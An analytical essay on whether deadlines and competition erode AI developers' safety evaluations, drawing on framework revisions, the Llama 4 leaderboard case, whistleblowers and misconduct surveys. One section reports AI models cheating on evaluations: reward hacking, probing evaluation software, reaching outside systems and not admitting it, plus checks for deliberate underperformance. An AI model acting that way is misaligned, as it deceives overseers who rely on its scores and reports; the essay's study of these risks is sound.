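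The people who spoke anonymously to the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times* were angry enough to risk their jobs, and they could have reported fraud if they knew of any. None did, which is some evidence that there was no fraud. That evidence is weaker if only a few people handled a particular result, as at Volkswagen.

OpenAI's o3-mini report gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for the newer model. A careful reader could notice the gap, though others might have come away reassured. The omission would be deceptive only if OpenAI had said or implied that it had run the test, or had run it and hidden a bad result.

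### Does automation make a short test as good?

OpenAI's main answer to the *Financial Times* was that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If the company was right, the drop in testing time from months to days reflects more efficient testing and isn't evidence that reviews were rushed.

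Automation clearly helps with repetition. A program that makes 1,000 attempts overnight is practically certain to catch behaviour that appears in 2% of attempts, which a tester with time for only 25 would probably miss. But the extra attempts help only if someone has found the request that brings out the behaviour and the grading program recognises it.

To check for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic staff drew 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests at random and had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each for suspicious signs. A researcher then read the grader's responses for every record that scored high enough. This saves much time and is probably better than having tired people skim 1,000 long records. But the researcher reviewed only what the older model had flagged, so any underperformance the model missed would also have escaped human review.

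Some safety testing stays slow even when other tests are automated. When researchers compare biologists who attempt a task with a model's help to people who attempt it without, the study takes as long as the participants need. Apollo needed an experiment that nobody had designed yet, and more automated runs of existing experiments would not have provided it.

Fast testing can also be expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the British institute warned that developers and governments may underestimate what a model can do if they test it cheaply. The warning concerned hacking, where more computing power can let a model keep trying for longer. A company that replaced months of human work with a large computing budget might have a good case for a shorter review. But the people who complained about o3 said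 that OpenAI had cut resources as well as time, and if so, efficiency explains less of the change.

The automation argument is therefore plausible for familiar risks with well-made tests, but weak for new risks and for strange results that a person has to investigate. We can't tell from public evidence how much of a safety review falls into each group.

An experiment could estimate what share of a model's serious faults a short review catches. An independent team could take a model that a developer had already released after a short automated review, and test it for several months without seeing the developer's results. Suppose the short review had found 12 serious faults and the long one found 15, with nine on both lists. If the two teams had searched independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 12 × 15 ÷ 9, or 20, and the short review would have caught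 60% of them. But some faults are easier to find than others, so both teams would tend to find the same ones. The true total would then probably be higher than 20, and the short review's share below 60%.

Results from ten or twenty models, made by several developers, would show whether short reviews regularly miss serious faults and which kinds they miss. Results from one model would prove little. Comparing long and short reviews would be misleading if companies had chosen the lengths themselves, because developers may test a model for longer when they are already worried about it. The study of drug deadlines had the same problem.

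Investigators would also need companies' internal records to connect any missed faults with launch dates. The most useful record would list the tests staff had planned before they knew the launch date, the time and computing power they requested and received, and the tests they dropped or postponed until after release. A graph of faults found per day would also help. If testers had stopped finding new faults by the fourth day of a seven-day review, the last three days were probably a formality, but if they were still finding new ones every day when the model was released, the review probably ended because of the launch date.

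## Can a developer cheat on a safety test that it writes itself?

Volkswagen could not shorten the American emissions test or raise the limit on nitrogen oxides, so its engineers changed the car. An AI developer usually chooses the tasks, the amount of testing and the capability threshold for its own safety evaluations, so it could change any of these if an evaluation threatened a launch date.

### Who sets the limit and who runs the test

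In the United States, regulators set the emissions limit, published the test procedure and issued the certificates. A carmaker could lobby for a looser limit but could not adopt one on its own, and any laboratory with the right equipment could repeat the test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves nearly all of these decisions to the company. OpenAI chooses which dangers to track and describes each capability threshold in words. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff turn that description into automated tests and decide in advance which score would suggest a model has crossed the threshold. If the score is lower, the Safety Advisory Group can end the inquiry or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory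 study or a review by outside experts. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them.

Developers have good reasons to write their own tests, since they know their models best and need to revise the tests as they learn. A fixed public test is also predictable. Volkswagen exploited that weakness, and a developer could do the same by training a model on published safety questions. Keeping the questions inside the company does not prevent this, because the people who train the model work there too. It would be harder to train for questions that only an outside evaluator knows.

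Ferrara distinguishes a test's stated criterion from its intended purpose. Volkswagen had to alter its cars to meet the criterion while defeating the purpose. A developer that writes its own test can get the same result by altering the test, and may do so by accident.

### Four ways to keep a launch date

When a check is blocking a launch, a company can falsify the result, tune the product to the test, narrow the test or change the threshold. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these differ.

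Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 40% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. The safeguards would take two months to build. Testers spend five days trying different prompts and tools, and get the model to complete 33% of the tasks. Three more weeks of this work would bring it to 46%, but the launch is on day six. The table compares stopping on day five with the other three options, assuming for those three that testers started early enough to reach 46% before the launch.

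| Option | What staff do | What the company reports | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify the result | Reach 46% and write down 33% | 33%, below the threshold | No |
| Tune the product to the test | Train the model to fail tasks that look like the test, though it can still do similar work for users | 33%, below the threshold | The score is, but it misrepresents the model |
| Narrow the test | Stop after five days | 33%, below the threshold | Yes, as a result of five days' testing |
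| Change the threshold | Reach 46% and raise the threshold to 50% | 46%, below the threshold | Yes |

Only falsifying the result and tuning the product resemble what Volkswagen did. Its software tuned the car to the test, and its employees then made false statements to keep the certificates. A developer can narrow the test or change the threshold without lying, and everyone involved may believe they are acting properly.

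In the example, the company could truthfully report that the model scored 33% in its tests, but it would be false to say that the model cannot complete 40% of the tasks, though the staff might sincerely believe it. It also matters what they knew when they stopped on day five. If the score was still rising by two points a day, they could have predicted that the model would cross the threshold within four more days. A company that knew this and published only the final score would be much closer to deception than one whose testers had made no progress since day two.

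Even apart from the missing three weeks, the score is less reassuring than it looks. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the hacking work that matters, a score of 33% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 24% to 42%.

In its framework, OpenAI acknowledges the main problem by treating any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and it promises to account for this uncertainty. But its rules on measuring capabilities set no minimum testing time or fixed safety margin. A margin would remove much of the temptation to stop early. If past models had gained up to 15 points from several more weeks of work, the developer could require the safeguards at 25% instead of 40%, and the model in the example would need them on day five. The drawback is that this would delay some models that would never have reached 40%.

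No public evidence shows that a frontier AI developer has falsified a safety result. Real cases resemble each of the other three options, though some concern benchmarks rather than safety.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

The best-documented case of tuning is Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick, which came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena in April 2025, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When Meta released the public version, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done so well in LMArena's comparisons. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the customised version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers.

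LMArena also tested the public version. It came 32nd, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A fall of 30 places suggests that the tuning made a large difference, at least to how much LMArena's voters liked the model.

Meta had a better defence than Volkswagen. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". However, Meta did not tell people that the result did not apply to the model they could download. LMArena wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it tightened the policy. A rule that LMArena had to clarify afterwards is much weaker than an emissions law, so "defeat device" is a harsh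 term for what Meta did.

A company can also gain an advantage by entering many versions of a model and publicising the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists at least 18 private entries on LMArena that it attributes to Meta, with code names such as "kronus" and "polus". The models had described themselves as Llama, trained by Meta. Suppose 18 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 18 would on average score about 18 points above its true level by luck alone. Companies have ordinary reasons to try out many versions, so the list does not show that Meta set out to benefit from luck.

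In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports LeCun as saying that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

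LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was unhappy with Meta's AI work, so he had reasons to be harsh. But he was also a senior insider, and his account fits what outsiders had already found on LMArena. The Llama 4 case therefore shows that staff at a frontier AI developer will tune a model to a test that matters for its reputation. In his quoted remarks, LeCun explained how the team got better scores but didn't say whether a launch date or a capability target pushed them to do it, so the case doesn't establish that they were under the kind of pressure Volkswagen's engineers faced.

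### Narrowing the test

A developer can narrow its testing by shortening it, as in the invented example, or by removing a subject. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a danger under its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company would handle the risk through other policies, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Persuasion did not meet the criteria for the dangers the framework tracks, which include harm that is severe and either immediate or irreversible.

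This is a coherent reason, but OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision. After that, no persuasion test score, however high, could delay a launch under the framework. Fortune (2025) noted that studies had found chatbots highly persuasive, but added that this ability is not necessarily dangerous. It also reported that some members of the European Parliament were similarly worried about a draft EU code of practice, which had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

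OpenAI also limited repeat testing. Once it decides that a model is below the High threshold, versions it makes by fine-tuning or compressing that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. This saves testers from repeating work, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the later ones. In the invented example, a developer that cleared the model at 33% could release several versions of it before anyone discovered that the model could reach 46%.

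OpenAI gave its faster release schedule as one reason for the 2025 revision. It could now improve models more often, so it needed automated tests that "work well for a faster cadence of model deployment", with periodic deep dives to check that those tests still measured the right things. This is unusually direct evidence that the pace of launches shaped the design of safety tests, though it doesn't show that the tests got worse. OpenAI took the pace of releases as given and looked for tests fast enough to match it. A company could instead decide how long a good test takes and schedule its releases around that.

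### Changing the threshold or what it requires

The same revision allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, which would limit how much its own safeguards could help. To relax its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the danger had changed, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

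The promise to acknowledge the change is the strongest of these conditions because outsiders can check it. OpenAI judges the others itself, and would probably do so just after a rival's release, when the pressure to launch is greatest. In December 2025, the company's leaders responded to a rival's model with a code red, even though nobody claimed that the rival had neglected safety.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published shortly after the revision, was positive about the framework's structure and its attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. The critic objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that they worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework requires risk to be "sufficiently minimized", and a company could claim to meet that standard whether it required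 80% or 99% certainty, though the higher requirement might force it to delay a launch that the lower one would allow.

Anthropic made a larger change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised in the original version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic now commits to publishing safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

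Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that promises to act alone no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic also admitted its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, adds that the policy had always allowed the company to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

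Ambiguity is a real problem, because if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rule that stops all work there invites argument, and staff who want to launch will tend to argue that the model is below it. Kaplan's reason is harder to separate from the pressure that worries critics. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic's argument still has some force, since a pause by one company might do little for safety if a less careful company took the lead. But an employee who had relied on the old rule to justify a delay could no longer cite it.

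The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025, and then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision could mean that the company is correcting mistakes quickly, or that it is loosening rules as they begin to constrain it. For several of the recent changes, Anthropic published marked-up comparisons with the previous version, which Volkswagen's engineers could not have done for their test software without exposing the cheating. Readers can use these comparisons to check whether those changes corrected mistakes or loosened rules.

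The first serious test of OpenAI's rules on the most dangerous models came in August 2026. Its framework required the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This was less than a halt, but the rule may not have applied, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was over the threshold.

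In 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching those thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This was 11 days after the warning about Astra and two weeks before OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that in July the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework, which it described as streamlining before a possible stock-market listing. A company may have sound reasons to rewrite its rules once it has met the situation they were written for, but its staff then have to write them while a finished or nearly finished model is waiting.

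### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's own rules?

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute was over one sentence in OpenAI's safety framework. SB 53, which took effect in January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so.

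GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required specific protections against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that the Safety Advisory Group's experts agreed.

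The text of OpenAI's framework gives each side some support. Its table of dangers lists protections against misbehaving models as a requirement for large-scale internal use at the High cybersecurity level, with no condition about autonomy. That condition appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the harm the protections are meant to prevent and mentions cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore had some basis for its reading, since it makes sense to interpret a protection in light of its purpose. But someone who looked only at the list of requirements would probably side with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

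OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card, which it released with the model. The timing is a problem even if the clarification was honest, because a company that settles the meaning of a rule on launch day already knows which reading would let the launch go ahead.

Nolan also reported that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure a model's independence and relied on stand-in tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The allegation was still unproven when Nolan reported it, and it concerned a missing protection rather than a false test result.

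### When the model learns to pass the test

A test can also produce a misleading score even if no employee decides to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a programming task may count as solved when a set of checks runs without errors. A model can then earn the reward by writing a working program or by disabling the checks. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, so the model may disable the checks more often even though no engineer wanted it to. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the American standards agency, explains that models that learn such methods in training may also use them in evaluations.

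AISI, the British institute, measured cheating by AI models in July 2026. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it was outside a task's scope or against its rules and served as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not there was any intent to deceive. In the tasks, models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked a computer that was not the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

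All five models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and warned that this search might have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. The rates include failed attempts. AISI staff also read records by hand to keep cheating from inflating the institute's published scores.

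Successful cheating seems to be rarer. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's records and found that between 0.1% and 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and method, had succeeded through cheating. These figures are also lower bounds. The highest came from a test in which models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw but crashed the server instead.

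AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

One incident looks a little like the scandals at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo. AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model kept looking for ways around it until it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. NIST describes a similar experiment in which researchers deliberately made benchmark tasks impossible, and some leading models cheated in most cases. Impossible goals evidently lead models to take shortcuts too. But a model has no job to lose, and these results are not evidence about how its developers behave under pressure.

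Cheating of this kind also usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a safety evaluation. A model that finds the answer online seems better at hacking than it is, which could lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. The same behaviour helps a team meet a capability target by raising the model's score. Deliberate underperformance, which Anthropic's staff looked for in Claude Opus 4.6, makes a model look less capable and could allow a dangerous one to pass the evaluation.

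Engineers in a hurry may leave more loopholes in training tasks, which could lead models to cheat more, but AISI's study did not compare models by how much time their developers had. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and thought that the details of training mattered a great deal. In the experiment with impossible benchmarks that NIST summarized, however, more capable models generally cheated more. To test whether deadlines matter, researchers would need to compare how long each developer spent checking its training tasks with how often its models cheated.

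The evidence is better for a link between haste and undetected cheating. Somebody has to read the records to find out whether a high score is genuine, and AISI warned that faster releases could put pressure on outside evaluators and leave them too little time to do this. It also said that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who know that their model cheats on a benchmark and publish the score without checking are responsible for the result, even if they did not deliberately teach the model to cheat.

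### What could an outsider notice?

Users exposed Meta's tuned entry on LMArena within days because they could compare it with the public model. This was like driving the Volkswagen on a real road, and it cost almost nothing. An outsider can sometimes check a safety evaluation the same way, by giving the released model the same tasks and seeing whether it scores much higher than the developer reported.

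Safety evaluations are harder to check than leaderboard scores for two reasons. First, OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities with versions of its models that almost never refuse, while customers get a version trained to decline dangerous requests. If an outsider's test produces a low score, it may only be measuring refusals. Second, developers rarely publish the tasks in full, with good reason if the tasks concern weapons. An outside evaluator with access to the version that does not refuse could avoid both problems.

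Falsified scores would therefore be hard to detect unless someone inside the company spoke up or an evaluator with the right access repeated the test. Readers can spot a narrowed test only if the developer reports how much effort it made. In the invented example, they can't interpret the 33% score correctly unless they know that testers spent five days and were still making progress. Changes to a published threshold are the easiest to notice. The Midas Project made its case about GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing the system card with the framework, without access to the model's internals.

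This gives companies a perverse incentive, because OpenAI would have been harder to accuse if its published rule had been vaguer.

### What the law adds

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. GovAI notes that these frameworks have now served as a foundation for legislation in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the EU (the AI Act). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can show that they comply.

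SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious a breach is and how long it lasts. That is a small sum for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but a public finding that it misled people about safety could hurt it far more by driving away customers and damaging trust. Employees who want more time can also argue more strongly for it by warning that launching on schedule would be illegal.

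The law largely lets developers decide what goes in their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the requirement as adopting a safety plan of your choice, communicating honestly about it and changing it as needed. A developer that tests for two weeks has broken its plan if it promised three, but probably not if it promised "appropriate testing". The law therefore makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. It also gives staff a stronger reason to keep a model's score below a threshold, just as a binding legal limit made cheating worthwhile for Volkswagen.

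In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU. The company said that it would keep using its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires, and that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Having two documents lets OpenAI experiment with stricter rules without making each one a legal obligation, but it could also make it harder to hold the company to those rules when they delay a launch. OpenAI has not said that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute led to the new document, and the need to comply with two sets of laws would be reason enough to write it.

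The ban on misleading statements may do more than the duty to follow a plan. It could apply to a company that presents five days of testing as a full measure of what its model can do, even if every number is correct. But someone would first have to discover the missing weeks. Emissions law has stronger tools for that, and Ferrara's examples include monitoring products after sale, legal standing for third parties and strict liability, which does not require proof of intent. A smaller step would be to require developers to report how long they tested, how the score changed over that time and which planned tests they left out. This would not stop a company from launching on day six, but it would let everyone see that the score was still rising when testing ended.

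## Would highly skilled and sought-after staff refuse to cut corners?

Outsiders may be unable to tell that a test ended too early, but the people who ran it can. They can refuse to approve the result, complain to executives or resign. AI researchers seem much freer to do these things than Wells Fargo's branch staff were, which is a reason to doubt that pressure would affect them in the same way. The argument has three premises:

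1. AI researchers can easily find other work.
2. Refusing to cut corners therefore costs them little.
3. People who can refuse at little cost do refuse.

If all three are true, targets and launch dates may make these employees' jobs unpleasant but cannot force them to cheat.

### Hard to replace

The first premise has good support, at least for the best researchers. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a late-2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, values a good AI researcher at tens of millions of dollars and argues that if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, their employer would want to negotiate. The podcast host Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, adds that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

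Both writers want employees to use this influence, so they have a reason to exaggerate it, but some researchers' careers support their claims. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned in May 2024. By July 2026 he was at Anthropic, according to the signatory list of Pacing the Frontier (2026), an open letter from AI company employees. Jacob Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

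Wells Fargo's branch staff could apparently find other jobs too, since about a third of its tellers left in 2010. But the bank replaced them and kept the same sales goals. The contrast with AI companies is still strong, mainly because an AI company loses something valuable when a leading researcher leaves.

The contrast with Volkswagen is weaker. Its engineers were skilled professionals who understood exactly what the software did. Some objected in 2006 and again years later, but their superiors overruled them and the work went ahead. The fraud also depended on their expertise, because an unskilled employee could not have written software that recognised an emissions test. Rival carmakers probably didn't compete for these engineers as fiercely as AI companies compete for researchers, but Volkswagen could not have replaced them as easily as a bank replaces tellers.

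Employees of AI companies also differ in how sought-after they are. Someone who runs safety evaluations may have fewer job offers than someone who designs new training methods. Competing frontier AI developers have launch deadlines too, so an evaluator who leaves one company because of the rush may well find the same rush at the next.

### What refusing costs

AI companies usually give employees their shares in stages, a process called vesting, and people who leave early lose their unvested shares. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still held shares in OpenAI, but said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

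The prospect of losing shares didn't stop Coxon, but he had put in only four months. An employee with several years of shares still to vest would give up more. A rival can offer new shares to make up for the loss, but someone who leaves the industry gets no such offer, and someone whose public criticism puts off other employers may not get one either. Employees who refuse to cut corners therefore lose the least money by moving quietly to a competitor, which does little to stop the launch.

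In 2024 former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo's skills could have got him another job, but if he had signed, a new job would not have restored his right to criticise OpenAI.

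Sought-after staff can also lose their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger legal protection, describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. In the weeks before, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

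Later in 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, quotes critics who saw the firings as punishment for raising the alarm. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules.

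The public evidence is not enough to tell whether either case was retaliation. OpenAI did not say what the three researchers had shared, and companies can have good reasons to punish leaks. But either way, the cases may deter a colleague who is considering taking a worrying result to an outside group. They also show a limit to the argument from scarcity. Astral Codex Ten says companies are averse to firing dozens of researchers at once, but that gives little protection to someone who objects alone.

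The second premise is therefore true mainly for people who want to leave and keep quiet. Those who want to stay and object, or to tell outsiders what they know, have more to lose by refusing.

### How scientists behave under pressure

The third premise assumes that skilled people who can safely refuse to cut corners will want to. Academic scientists offer a partial test because, like AI researchers, they have long training and belong to a profession that expects them to report results honestly.

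*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a survey sent to researchers at every Dutch university and university medical centre. The questions covered the previous three years, and 6,813 researchers completed the survey. For the two most serious offences, the survey added an element of chance to the answers, so a "yes" did not prove that the respondent had committed the offence.

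An estimated 8.3% of the researchers surveyed had fabricated or falsified research at least once, meaning they had made up results or manipulated materials or data. And 51.3% said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 lesser faults, which the survey called questionable research practices. The two most common were not submitting valid negative results for publication and saying too little about a study's flaws.

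Scientists who felt more pressure to publish reported more questionable practices short of fraud. Each increase of one standard deviation in pressure multiplied the odds that a scientist frequently engaged in such a practice by 1.22, which would raise a share of 51% to about 56%. The odds ratio for fabrication and falsification was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.59, so the survey doesn't show whether pressure makes fraud more common, less common or neither.

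This resembles what employees and companies have described in AI, with several accounts of rushed reviews and none of an invented result. A skilled tester would probably recognise and refuse an order to record a false score. An order to stop testing on Thursday is harder to refuse because it may be reasonable. The same tester might shorten the passage on a test's limitations without feeling they had done anything wrong.

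The survey's response rate was about 21% where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate it, and people with something to hide may have been less willing to answer. Participants also answered only once, so the survey cannot show that pressure came before the corner-cutting. Scientists who had cut corners might have been more inclined to blame pressure.

Many academics are also skilled but not sought after, since permanent posts are scarce. Comparing ranks helps a little with this problem, because professors usually have the most secure jobs.

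| Rank | Average publication pressure, from 1 to 7 | At least one frequent questionable practice | Fabrication or falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD candidates and junior researchers | 3.8 | 52.5% | 8.9% |
| Postdocs and assistant professors | 4.2 | 52.3% | 7.3% |
| Associate and full professors | 3.7 | 48.9% | 8.9% |

Professors did only slightly better on questionable practices. They did no better on fabrication and falsification, although each of those estimates could be off by three or four percentage points. Secure people are less afraid of losing their jobs, but they aren't less ambitious. An AI researcher with five job offers may still badly want their model to top a leaderboard.

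Of the factors in the survey, respondents' belief that reviewers would detect bad practice had the strongest link with fabrication and falsification. Each standard deviation increase in that belief was associated with 38% lower odds of either. If the same holds for AI companies, knowing that an outside evaluator will repeat a test may do more to keep staff honest than having other job offers.

More recent surveys partly support this. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, questioned 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Britain, the United States, Croatia and Austria. They concluded that questionable practices were widespread but that researchers did not use them systematically. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey of 244 researchers in Ethiopia, linked publication pressure to about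 three times the odds of misconduct. The confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 9.95, so the link could be almost nothing or very strong. The survey also counted plagiarism and false claims of authorship as misconduct, so it is a poor guide to data fabrication.

Estimates of how common fraud is depend heavily on whether researchers ask scientists about themselves or about their colleagues. Three meta-analyses summarised in *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* found that 2% to 3% of scientists admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, while 14% to 30% said they had seen it in colleagues. Several scientists may have seen the same offence, and people may be reluctant to admit their own. On any of these figures, most scientists do not commit fraud, but training and professional standards do not prevent all of it.

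### Resignations and open letters

AI employees have often objected in public. Leike resigned from OpenAI days after it launched GPT-4o, a model its testers had a single week to evaluate. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to the *Washington Post* article in the Sun Journal. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

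Pacing the Frontier, published in July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatures by the end of that month, far more than the letter of 2024. But it may not have been a protest, since Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed it were agreeing with their leaders. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that both companies responded sympathetically.

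The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter also called for neither a stop nor a pause, and that its supporters disagreed among themselves. One Google employee signed even though he thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. The letter is better evidence of pressure than of resistance to it, because executives and staff jointly said that each company faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

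Coxon's resignation in September was riskier for him and got far more attention. His post announcing it had more than 115 million views by the next day. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

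Several people who kept their jobs then spoke out under their own names. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. The Irish Times reports that Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and that Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

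Others began to organise. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to help employees hold their companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the effort, encouraged those still in their jobs to think about how to use their "leverage in staying".

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even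 when it costs us" and that the company had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

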